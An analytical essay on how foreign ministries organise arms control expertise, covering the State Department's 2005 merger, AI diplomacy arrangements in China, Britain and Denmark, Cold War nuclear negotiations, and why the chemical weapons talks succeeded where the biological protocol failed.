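The State Department had already merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005 and expanded a third bureau, which checked whether other countries were complying with treaties. It wanted to focus on new threats such as nuclear terrorism, reduce inefficiency and overlap, and have fewer managers. GAO's *State Department* (2009) examined the results.

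| Affected bureaus | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and functions | 30 | 26 |
| Staff positions | 440 | 434 |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| Staff at the rank just below | 64 | 80 |
| Foreign Service positions | 48 | 43 |
| Foreign Service positions left vacant | 8 | 12 |

The merger reduced the number of offices but hardly changed the number of staff. The department had not defined "inefficiency" or "too many managers", so it couldn't show that it had reduced either. Some teams remained overworked while others had too little to do.

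The loss of expertise was easier to see. The office that dealt with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lost nine of its 14 staff. Officials told the GAO that this had limited the office's ability to monitor the agency's technical aid programme.

The way the department carried out the merger may have contributed to the departures. Four political appointees ran it at first, without any career officials, and chose the acting office directors. They asked staff which jobs they wanted before telling them what the new offices would do. The GAO judged that the department had fully or largely followed only one of eight recommended practices for a merger. Immediately after the merger, civil servants left the new bureau at a higher rate than average.

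The GAO's evidence is limited because it had no similar group of bureaus that avoided the merger for comparison, and because the department was also moving Foreign Service officers to Iraq and Afghanistan at the time, which explains some of the vacancies. A smaller staff also doesn't always prevent an agreement. The merger cut the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia from 22 to four, which one senior official counted as a success, and the United States then negotiated the New START treaty with Russia in 2009 and 2010. We can't tell from the GAO's figures whether a larger team would have got better terms.

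The 2025 reorganisation carries a greater risk of losing expertise than the one in 2005, because the department combined it with layoffs, whereas in 2005 it tried to keep its experienced staff.

### China, Britain and Denmark

China's foreign ministry speaks for the country at the United Nations, and its arms control department deals with military AI. Other bodies control the domestic industry. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies, not including the foreign ministry, issued the country's rules on generative AI. The commerce ministry runs export controls and works with the science ministry on the list of technologies that Chinese companies may not freely sell abroad.

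A Chinese diplomat who offers to share information about AI incidents may need several other ministries to supply it, so foreign negotiators would want to know whether those ministries had agreed. Organisation charts are a particularly poor guide to influence in China, because the foreign ministry answers to the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which makes its decisions in private.

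Britain's technology department, created in 2023, leads on AI. It includes the AI Security Institute, whose staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Foreign Office has the embassies and most of the experience of negotiating treaties. The departments jointly fund a network of science and innovation officers in British embassies, through whom the technology department learns something about foreign governments without having its own diplomatic service.

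The British arrangement keeps technical staff close to the minister responsible for AI. Negotiators arguing over which tests a company should run can ask people who run such tests. The main disadvantage is that two ministers have to agree on a position, and the AI minister may know less than the foreign secretary about what India or Brazil would accept.

In 2017 Denmark appointed Casper Klynge, a career diplomat, as the world's first technology ambassador, with an office in Silicon Valley. The Danish government reasoned that some technology companies had as much influence as many states, so it should deal with them directly. Dealing with companies directly makes particular sense for AI, because they know things about their models that few governments do.

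A technology ambassador can bring companies and governments together, but can't negotiate a treaty with a company. Denmark is also too small to put much pressure on a company by itself, and its main legal power over the industry comes through the European Union. In 2022 the State Department worked with Denmark on a pledge to use technology in support of democracy, and Love-Grayer reports that companies, civil society groups and governments from over 100 countries signed it. Signing a pledge is much easier than accepting inspections, so this is little evidence of whether the Danish approach would help with a binding agreement.

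None of these foreign ministries controls the technology it negotiates about. The British design gives negotiators access to the most technical knowledge, while Denmark's gives its diplomats the closest contact with industry. It is hard to say which works best because the countries differ so much in power and in what they want from AI.

### Rotation and specialist knowledge

Rotating diplomats between posts can weaken a delegation in a long negotiation. Suppose each diplomat serves for three years and spends the first year learning the subject. If a treaty takes six years to negotiate, the delegation's negotiator will still be learning for two of those years. The other delegation might keep the same negotiator throughout, who would remember why both sides rejected a clause in the second year.

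Diplomats also have career reasons to avoid technical work. The GAO found that about 12 percent of Foreign Service officers in the old nonproliferation bureau were promoted each year in 2004 and 2005, compared with 40 percent in the regional bureaus. After the merger, the new bureau had two promotions in three years. A State Department task force proposed requiring experience in a functional bureau for promotion to the senior ranks, but the department had not acted on the task force's broader proposals by 2009.

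The leaders of the Bureau of Emerging Threats are mostly regional diplomats. Anny Vu, who runs it, was previously chargé d'affaires in Beijing. Two other leaders came from the bureaus for Latin America and for South and Central Asia, according to JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Vu's experience could be very useful in talks with China, but the bureau will need other people who can judge technical claims about AI.

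Rotation has some benefits. A diplomat who learns about AI in Washington may use that knowledge later in Nairobi or Geneva, and someone who changes jobs is less likely to become too attached to one set of companies or foreign officials. The cyber bureau's training course was a sensible compromise because it taught generalists enough to report accurately and recognise when they needed an expert, but a short course can't prepare someone to negotiate the details of an inspection system.

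### Pay and recruitment

The cyber bureau's first ambassador told the GAO that it would be hard to compete with private companies for skilled staff. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 a year in 2025, and a leading AI company may pay an experienced researcher several times that. Denmark has had a similar problem with diplomats, losing Klynge to Microsoft in 2020.

Foreign ministries don't need to hire many leading researchers. Their negotiators mostly need to understand what a clause would require and whether anyone could check compliance. For other technical work, ministries can borrow engineers from other agencies. The US State Department's cyber bureau had agreements with the Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, among others. Some specialists will also accept lower pay for a few years because they care about the work. Job security used to be another attraction,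 but it has been less convincing since the 2025 layoffs.

Governments can also bring in political appointees from industry. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists Jacob Helberg, who previously worked at Google, as under secretary for economic affairs. Appointees like him may know which commitments companies could keep, but they may also be too sympathetic to those companies. The Revolving Door Project has this concern about people who move between business and government in general.

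### Rivalry with other ministries

Even a well-staffed foreign ministry has to negotiate with departments that have more control over AI. An index in the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*, compiled before the reorganisation, lists AI offices in the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments as well as State. Commerce controls chip exports and sets technical standards, and the Treasury has led talks with China on AI. These departments can often grant or refuse something a foreign government wants, while the State Department usually has to ask them to do so.

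The State Department can gain influence by coordinating other departments. In 2023 it led a delegation of officials from the military's Cyber Command, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to meet Ukrainian ministers. The Ukrainians could deal with one American delegation instead of three or four. A foreign ministry can do this only if the other departments think it understands the subject, so if it loses specialists it may also lose the lead.

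Senators asked Cassady at his confirmation hearing in April 2026 whether the United States should send advanced chips to China. He said he didn't yet have a strong view but promised to study the question. Nominees often avoid difficult questions. Three months later, a Commerce Department under secretary told Congress that "very few" units of one advanced Nvidia chip had gone to China and Hong Kong, which implied that shipments had begun before Cassady took office.

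## Nuclear arms control in the archives

Historians can follow the nuclear negotiations of the 1960s and 1970s almost day by day because the US government has declassified many of the instructions, cables and minutes. The State Department's Office of the Historian publishes them in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, and the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, publishes others. A reader can often see what a delegation asked for, what the president's advisers thought of the request, and what the delegation did with the answer.

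The test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the SALT I agreements of 1972 are useful to compare because one small body, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked on all of them. Its influence on the president changed a great deal over that period.

### Why Congress created a separate agency

President Eisenhower's administration handled disarmament inside the State Department. In 1960 it gathered its disarmament diplomats into one unit, largely to answer John F. Kennedy's complaint that Eisenhower had not taken arms control seriously. At Kennedy's request, Congress created a separate agency in September 1961, and the unit moved there. John McCloy, who sponsored the bill for Kennedy's administration, told senators in effect that arms control was too important to be "buried in the State Department", according to a later statement to the Senate Homeland Security and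 Governmental Affairs Committee.

McCloy's worry made sense because the State Department has to keep allies content, and an arms treaty with Moscow could easily upset West Germany or France. If the official in charge reported only to the Secretary of State, such a treaty might never reach the president. The new law made the Agency's director an adviser to the president. The Agency also recruited its own scientists, which the State Department lacked, as James Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. Goodby worked on the test ban at the Agency, so he is well informed but not neutral.

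Independence also had a drawback. Goodby points out that the move took most of the test ban's advocates out of the State Department, which left the department's policy to people with other priorities.

### The 1963 test ban

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests. Their scientists thought instruments could detect explosions in the air from a distance. Underground explosions were harder to identify, because on a seismograph they can look like earthquakes. A ban on all tests therefore seemed to require inspectors on Soviet soil, and the talks turned into a long argument about how many visits the inspectors could make.

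In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) trace the negotiations over the number of inspections allowed each year. American negotiators at first wanted about 20, then lowered this to eight to ten. Kennedy would have considered five or six if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. Khrushchev sometimes offered two or three and sometimes none. In Putnam's terms, the two sides' ranges never overlapped, but at their closest they were only two inspections apart.

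An American diplomat may have made this gap harder to close. In late 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In December Khrushchev wrote to accept this "offer", and Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Dean's aide confirmed Dean's version, but Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower figure. Even a more careful conversation might not have saved the complete ban. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, a risk that three inspections would also have carried.

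The treaty that the three governments signed avoided inspections by leaving underground tests legal. American officials had raised this idea as early as 1959, and Llewellyn Thompson, then ambassador in Moscow, suggested reviving part of it in June 1961. The Soviets had always refused, and Goodby remembers that hardly anyone in Washington thought they would agree. In the summer of 1962, an Agency bureau under Jacob Beam, a specialist on the Soviet Union, drafted a limited treaty anyway and cleared it with the other departments, while the British embassy followed its progress through a special channel. On 27 August, Western negotiators presented two drafts, one for a complete ban with inspections and one for a limited ban without them.

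The leaders then restarted the talks themselves. Kennedy, Khrushchev and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, exchanged secret messages, and in June 1963 Kennedy made a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised. On 2 July, Khrushchev publicly offered to accept a limited ban. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, officials in Washington took the idea much more seriously after that.

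Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, an under secretary of state and former governor of New York, to negotiate in Moscow. A note to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963) lists the nine people who left Washington with him. Five, including a consultant, came from the Agency. In his instructions of 10 July, Kennedy told Harriman to seek the most comprehensive ban he could get and to settle for the limited one if necessary. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide on the trip, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the spirit of the orders was that Kennedy wanted a treaty and did not want to haggle about numbers.

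The consultant, a young seismologist called Frank Press, was there to help negotiate inspections. Kaysen recalled that soon after arriving, Press telephoned every Soviet geophysicist he knew and found them all out of town or unavailable. Press concluded that there would be no complete ban, and two days later he went home. He was right, because Khrushchev ruled out all inspections when the talks opened on 15 July.

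From then on Kennedy and his advisers supervised the drafting closely. Harriman gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet negotiators accepted a right to withdraw from the treaty. The next day, someone at the White House remarked that the delegation had "pact fever" and needed slowing down, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*. Kennedy joined a discussion of three versions of the withdrawal clause. George Ball, another under secretary of state, doubted that the Senate would accept the Soviet version, because it would have let a country leave for reasons unrelated to nuclear tests. The group also amended Harriman's instructions on several other subjects and told him not to agree to a summit without further orders.

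The delegation won at least one argument with Washington. On 24 July, officials there noticed that the treaty banned test explosions "or any other nuclear explosion", which opponents might read as a ban on using nuclear weapons in war. Kennedy agreed to ask for a clarifying sentence in the communiqué. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that Kaysen then telephoned from Moscow to say that the delegation thought a clarification would do more harm than the ambiguity, and had agreed with the British not to raise the matter. Kennedy dropped the request and asked only that Harriman mention the point to Khrushchev, so that the administration could tell the Senate it had done so. The negotiators initialled the treaty the next day with the phrase intact, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

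Harriman therefore had some influence over tactics and wording, but very little over the aim. He also judged correctly that Moscow would sign without the non-aggression pact it was demanding. Khrushchev was already willing to accept a limited ban, so another experienced envoy could probably have reached a similar agreement.

The Agency had most of its influence in the previous year. Goodby thinks that without it the decisions behind the treaty would probably have slipped into Kennedy's expected second term, because every other department had a higher priority. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, preferred a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons. Thompson wanted talks with Moscow about the whole relationship. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep testing. *Office Diary* (Seaborg, 1963) gives Goodby's view some independent support. Glenn Seaborg,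 who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that Rusk opened a meeting with the president that June by asking William Foster, the Agency's director, to summarise the Agency's paper.

Goodby gives similar credit to Macmillan and to the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, a friend of Kennedy's who had once negotiated on the test ban. This makes the Agency's effect harder to isolate. The limited treaty was also short, and American officials had discussed the idea for years, so they could perhaps have drafted it quickly after Khrushchev's speech.

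### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Rusk's proposed declaration eventually led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Rusk began sounding out Britain, France and West Germany in December 1962, and the Office of the Historian credits the treaty to his initiative. Goodby describes the treaty as the Agency's next major project. Both descriptions are fair, because some of the strongest resistance to the treaty came from Rusk's own department.

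The State Department's policy planners and its European bureau were promoting the Multilateral Force, a nuclear-missile fleet that several NATO countries would run together. They hoped that a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. The Soviet government feared that the fleet would bring West Germany closer to having one, so it was unlikely to sign a treaty that permitted the fleet. The fleet's supporters disliked any treaty that would forbid it.

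This dispute fits Miles's law quite well. Both groups were trying to prevent the same thing, but officials responsible for relations with Europe wanted to do it through the alliance, while officials responsible for arms control wanted a treaty. The Agency was not responsible for maintaining the alliance. In 1965 Foster argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a treaty could be worth some strain within NATO. The head of a State Department bureau would have found that much harder to write.

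The Agency still needed the president to choose. In July 1963 Harriman played down the subject in Moscow because the Soviet leaders showed no interest. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and soon afterwards President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the fleet. Even so, the first American draft treaty, in August 1965, left room for some kind of shared force. Rusk and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made the main progress on the wording in late 1966. The text would forbid handing nuclear weapons to anyone but not mention the American weapons already based in allied countries. The United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts in August 1967, with the article on inspections still blank, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

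The Agency probably deserves less credit here than for the test ban. Rusk was personally involved from the beginning, and few allies were enthusiastic about the fleet, so it might have failed even without Foster's opposition. But the Agency had kept arguing for a treaty while much of the State Department was committed to the fleet, which was an obstacle to one. When Johnson lost interest in the fleet, American officials already had an alternative policy.

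### SALT I and the back channel

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. The two governments wanted to limit long-range nuclear missiles and the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems meant to shoot them down. President Nixon chose Gerard Smith, the Agency's director, to lead the American delegation, which he did for the whole two and a half years. The Agency appeared to be at the height of its influence.

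By late 1970 the talks were stuck because Moscow wanted to limit ABM systems first, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told an aide that he would seek a breakthrough in his private channel with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, according to the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*. Tallo argues that Nixon had created the channel partly because he distrusted his officials. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes how Nixon and Kissinger used it to avoid the interagency process, without telling senior national security officials that the private talks existed.

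On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise. They would concentrate on an ABM agreement and, alongside it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Smith had learned of the private talks only shortly before.

Kissinger used the back channel to end a long deadlock in less than five months. He could also discuss Berlin and a possible summit with the same person, which Smith could not do. Secrecy helped because details of the disagreements were leaking to the press, and Congress was losing patience with defence spending. It is less clear how much time the channel saved overall. Smith's delegation might have reached the same compromise if Nixon had authorised it to offer one, and the two sides still needed another year to finish the agreements.

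The channel's main drawback was that Kissinger's drafting was poorly checked. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger writes that he helped to design his own instructions and that Nixon was not interested in the technical details of SALT. Nixon was therefore a poor check on Kissinger's wording, and most of the officials who could have checked it did not know about it. The channel excluded American diplomats but relied on Dobrynin, a career Soviet diplomat who had much less freedom than Kissinger because he was carrying out decisions that others had made in Moscow.

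One dispute arose because the May 1971 announcement did not specify whether the "certain measures" would cover missiles on submarines. Smith complained in his memoir, *Doubletalk*, that Kissinger had told Dobrynin the United States could accept either answer. The American military wanted the missiles included, so Kissinger had to reopen the question, and he settled it with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, on a secret visit to Moscow in April 1972. The final agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, compared with 710 on 44 for the United States. Critics thought this was far too generous. Kissinger defended the limit by arguing that the United States had no plans to build more missile submarines during the five years of the agreement, so it restrained only the Soviet side, even though it was high.

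The size of land-based missiles caused another. The agreement banned replacing "light" missiles with "heavy" ones but did not define "heavy". Instead, the two sides agreed that the dimensions of a missile silo could not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent. They did not say whether this applied to the depth, the diameter or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and on the square of its diameter:

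- If only the depth grows by 15 percent, the volume also grows by 15 percent.
- If only the diameter grows by 15 percent, the volume grows by 32 percent, because 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32.
- If both grow by 15 percent, the volume grows by 52 percent, because 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52.

The Soviet Union soon deployed a missile, the SS-19, that was much larger than the one it replaced. American critics accused Moscow of cheating, but Washington could cite only its own statement defining a heavy missile, which the Soviet side had never accepted. The SALT II treaty of 1979 closed this loophole by limiting the increase in a silo's volume to 32 percent.

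The back channel only partly caused this ambiguity. Soviet negotiators had also refused to define a heavy missile in the formal talks, and might have kept refusing even if the Americans had brought more engineers. But Kissinger settled the percentage during the Moscow summit of May 1972, while Smith's delegation was still in Helsinki. Someone who had spent two years on missile silos would have been more likely to ask which dimension the percentage applied to.

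Smith's delegation did much of the detailed work on the ABM Treaty, which contained definitions and rules on where each side could place its radars. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, though the two governments also argued over its meaning.

### How strategists' ideas reached the negotiators

Adler's 1992 study of arms control looks further back, at how governments came to think that limiting missile defences was sensible. In the late 1950s, American economists, physicists and strategists developed a theory of stable deterrence. Many of them were at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the air force. They argued that neither superpower would start a nuclear war if both were sure they could retaliate after being attacked. A system that shot down missiles could therefore make war more likely, because its owner might hope to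 survive the retaliation, and the other side would build more missiles in response.

Adler argues that these ideas reached policy mainly through people. Kennedy brought some of the group into government, including Jerome Wiesner, who became his science adviser. Others advised the Defense Department and the Agency. Soviet scientists heard the same arguments at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both sides met privately, and Soviet officials later heard them from American officials. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were dangerous. Kosygin found the idea absurd, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty limiting each country to two ABM sites.

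But both governments also had ordinary reasons to sign. ABM systems were expensive and might not work. Nixon was struggling to get Congress to fund his, and Moscow had reason to fear that the United States would win an ABM race because of its technology. If those reasons were enough, the strategists gave the leaders a respectable argument for something they would have done anyway.

Their failures support this objection. Many of the same experts also warned against putting several warheads on one missile, because a few such missiles could destroy many of the enemy's. But SALT I did not limit these warheads, which the American military badly wanted. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at Pugwash endorsed automatic seismic stations as a way to monitor a test ban. Khrushchev welcomed the proposal in a letter to Kennedy, but Wiesner advised that the stations could not replace inspections,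 and Kennedy refused to rely on them.

Still, interests alone do not easily explain why Kosygin dismissed the argument in 1967 but his government accepted a treaty based on it in 1972. Costs and technology had changed, but the strategists had also given both governments a reason not to see a limit on defences as surrender. Adler's account explains why the superpowers limited ABM systems in particular more convincingly than it explains why they wanted an agreement.

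### Why the Agency lost its independence

After the Cold War the Agency had fewer protectors. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, considered it one of several superfluous "Cold War agencies", according to ADST (2016). The Arms Control Association reported that the State Department had wanted to absorb it since the start of the Clinton administration. According to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999), Congress ordered the merger in 1998, and the Agency and its 250 employees became part of the State Department at midnight on 1 April 1999.

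Supporters of the merger had a reasonable case. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* argued that the Agency's mandate no longer suited the post-Cold War world. A Secretary of State who controls both arms control and alliances can weigh one against the other, while a separate agency may pursue a treaty regardless of the effect on other policies. The State Department negotiated New START without a separate agency, even after merging its arms control bureaus in 2005.

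Opponents of the merger worried about what would happen to the specialists. A commentary published by the Arms Control Association predicted that they would do badly once the State Department controlled their budget, their jobs and their dealings with Congress. Years later, John Holum, the Agency's last director, asked in the Association's *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* why the United States was degrading its ability to design and negotiate agreements. His criticism carries some weight because he had taken part in the merger and had high hopes for it.

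The Agency's history suggests that its legal independence mattered much less than the president's interest. Kennedy wanted a test ban, so Foster could get a proposal to him. Nixon put Smith in charge of the delegation, then negotiated without his knowledge. The Clinton administration delayed appointments to the Agency and often let other departments exclude it from interagency meetings, according to the same Arms Control Association commentary. A separate agency seems most useful for keeping a proposal under consideration when other departments have different priorities, but a president can still ignore the agency. A bureau inside the State Department could do much the same work if the Secretary protected its staff and passed on its advice.

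### Judging what would have happened otherwise

Declassified papers can clearly show that a delegation objected to a sentence and that the president then gave way, but not what would have happened if nobody had objected. Kennedy might have changed his mind overnight about the clarifying sentence of July 1963, or Khrushchev might have accepted it without complaint.

Goodby's claim about the test ban illustrates the difficulty. If the treaty had slipped into a second Kennedy term, negotiators would have been working in 1965 at the earliest. By then Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power, so a delay might have meant no treaty at all, or Johnson and Brezhnev might have signed the same text two years later. Historians can study what each leader wanted and make one outcome seem more likely, but no document can settle the question.

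The surviving papers also cover some people more fully than others. The Agency had no central filing system, and each office kept its own records, according to the National Archives' *Foreign Affairs*. The White House left detailed transcripts of its SALT discussions. According to the Office of the Historian, the editor of the State Department's volume on those talks added Agency records to balance the transcripts, and found that the messages between Smith and Kissinger often showed miscommunication. Records of the same meetings can also differ. Kissinger notes that his reports of his talks with Dobrynin describe insistent Soviet worries about China, while Dobrynin's reports contain little about them.

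### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. This left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but President Trump did not accept and wanted a treaty that included China. AP reported in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) that the 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in May to agree on a final document, for the third review conference in a row. The conference's Vietnamese president had repeatedly weakened the draft to seek consensus. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after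 four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the last version no longer called directly on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the association's director, wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three leaders still needed to instruct their senior diplomats and experts to develop serious proposals.

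## Chemical and biological weapons negotiations compared

Nuclear negotiators bargained mostly over weapons and sites that governments owned. Chemical and biological weapons are harder to police because the technology also has peaceful uses. A pesticide company may handle the ingredients of nerve gas, and a vaccine factory could grow anthrax. Diplomats in Geneva tried to write inspection rules for both kinds of weapon. They finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and 130 states signed it the following January. Talks on a protocol to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001.

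### How the chemical talks succeeded

In April 1984 George Bush, then the US vice-president, presented a draft ban to the Conference on Disarmament. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, but it became the basis of the "rolling text", a draft that recorded what delegates had agreed so far. The American plan included challenge inspections, which one state could demand at a suspicious site in another. Some Pentagon officials reportedly liked such strict terms because they expected the Soviet Union to reject them.

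In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. American departments then had to think about what foreign inspectors might see at their own secret sites. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a version that gave the host country more time and more control over access.

The negotiators also needed the cooperation of the chemical industry, because inspectors would visit its plants. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private American plant to find a procedure that would satisfy governments without disrupting the business. The Soviet Union and other states then ran similar trials. A trial lets a plant manager and an inspector argue about a particular room or set of records, which is easier to settle than a general fear of losing trade secrets.

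That September, Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for governments and chemical companies from more than 60 countries, and the industry publicly backed a ban. A treaty offered companies a way to repair their reputation and perhaps more predictable rules. Iraq had used mustard gas against Iran, and news reports in 1984 had linked Iraq's nerve gas programme to Western chemicals and West German equipment. Exporting countries had responded with controls, which they had coordinated since 1985 through an informal body called the Australia Group.

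By 1992 the rolling text was at least 220 pages long and many disputes remained. In January the Conference on Disarmament (1992) told its chemical weapons committee to aim for a final agreement that year, and appointed a German ambassador, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, to chair it. On 19 March Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, presented a complete draft treaty that kept all the agreed language and proposed a compromise on everything else. Australia had unusual technical continuity, as Robert Mathews, a Defence Department scientist, advised its delegations from 1984 until 2017, according to The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*.

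Evans stressed that his draft was not a rival to the rolling text, and 23 members of the Conference praised the draft. Von Wagner drew on it heavily for his own complete draft, which he released on 22 June. McCormack, in *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, claims that the talks would not have finished in 1992 without the Australian text. This claim is probably too strong, since von Wagner might have written a compromise without that text, and McCormack's article openly concentrates on Australia's achievements. But the Australian draft let von Wagner see how governments reacted to a full set of compromises before he had to propose his own.

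Von Wagner presented his draft as a single package, so a delegation that reopened one compromise risked losing another it liked. The United States accepted the package on 23 July, although the Australian text had differed from American positions on several important issues. Some developing countries still resented the Australia Group's export controls. In early August Australia's ambassador, speaking for the Group, promised that its members would review their controls on states that fully complied with the convention. Von Wagner offered a last set of changes on 7 August, and the Conference soon completed the text.

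Leaders intervened at several points. Bush, by then president, signed an agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev in June 1990 to destroy most of their countries' chemical weapons. In May 1991 he made two concessions that no delegation in Geneva could have made by itself. He dropped an American demand to keep 2 percent of the stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined, and he promised to give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty took effect.

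### How the biological talks failed

The Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspectors. In 1991 other governments wanted to negotiate a verification system to check that states were complying. The Bush administration blocked the talks, arguing that no international body could verify compliance in biology. It agreed only to a technical study, chaired by the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, which evaluated 21 possible measures.

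Participants and commentators read the study differently. The Arms Control Association (2001) reported the study's conclusion that useful measures were available. Kenneth Ward, who was deputy head of the US delegation to the negotiations that followed, called the results "vague and inconclusive" in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). The Clinton administration took a middle position, doubting that a protocol could verify compliance but thinking that more openness might deter cheating.

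In 1994 a special conference wrote the mandate for a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which Tóth also chaired. Western governments wanted it to cover compliance. Russia would agree only if it also covered definitions of the convention's terms, and developing countries insisted on a section about peaceful trade and scientific cooperation. Because the conference worked by consensus, all these demands went into the mandate. Ward argues that this doomed the talks, since any government that disliked the final bargain could point to its own part of the mandate and refuse to sign.

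Russia proposed definitions of more than a dozen terms. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it didn't know what the words meant. Russia also proposed quantities of germs below which a laboratory would count as peaceful. Under the convention, the test is a laboratory's purpose, which is a better test than quantity because a small culture can grow into a large supply within days. A quantity limit could have protected a weapons programme that kept only small stocks.

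Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the opposition to export controls. Under their plan, a government that refused to sell biological equipment might have had to defend its decision before a panel of experts, whose majority ruling would be binding. The government would have had to show that the buyer was pursuing weapons, which could have meant revealing its intelligence sources. Developing countries also proposed letting technical assistance visits use up the year's allowance of random visits to declared sites.

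Western governments might have resisted these proposals more effectively if they had agreed with each other. The European Union wanted to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, with broad declarations, random inspections and a large organisation to run them. One faction in Washington agreed, but another thought biology was too different from chemistry and wanted a much more modest protocol. Pentagon officials generally worried about exposing biodefence research, and Commerce officials about exposing companies' secrets. President Clinton called for an inspection system in his 1998 State of the Union address, but the factions kept arguing until 2000. The American delegation slowly moved from the modest design to a mixture of the two, which still did not satisfy the Europeans.

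Industry was less helpful in the biological weapons talks than it had been in the chemical ones. The main American drug-industry association opposed routine visits because a drug company's most valuable secrets may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows. Britain, Brazil, Australia and others held practice visits to biological sites during the 1990s, and British officials concluded that managers could protect confidential information. The US government had set a public example with a chemical plant in 1989, but it seems not to have done the same with an American drug company.

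On 30 March 2001 Tóth replaced the disputed draft with a complete text of his own, much as von Wagner had done. It met most Western aims but few of the Russian and Iranian ones. Russia and China objected to investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse inspections on national security grounds. On 4 May a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old draft.

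The new administration of George W. Bush had meanwhile ordered an interagency review, which recommended rejecting Tóth's text. On 25 July Ambassador Donald Mahley announced the rejection in Geneva. He said that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025). He argued that the protocol would do little to deter or expose cheats and would put security and business secrets at risk.

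Some delegations wanted to continue without the United States. Tóth decided against it because the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention*. At a review conference later that year, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The chairman suspended the conference for a year to prevent its complete failure.

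### Explanations for the difference

Diplomatic technique cannot fully explain the different outcomes, because both chairmen used the same one. Tóth was also experienced, having led the biological work since 1992. The two negotiations differed more in how much had been prepared beforehand. When von Wagner produced his text, companies had publicly accepted a ban, several countries had tested inspections, the two largest owners of chemical weapons had made a deal with each other, and Australia had tried out a complete compromise. Tóth had much less of this preparation. But the comparison cannot show that better preparation would have saved the protocol, since it was easier to prepare when Moscow and the companies wanted a treaty.

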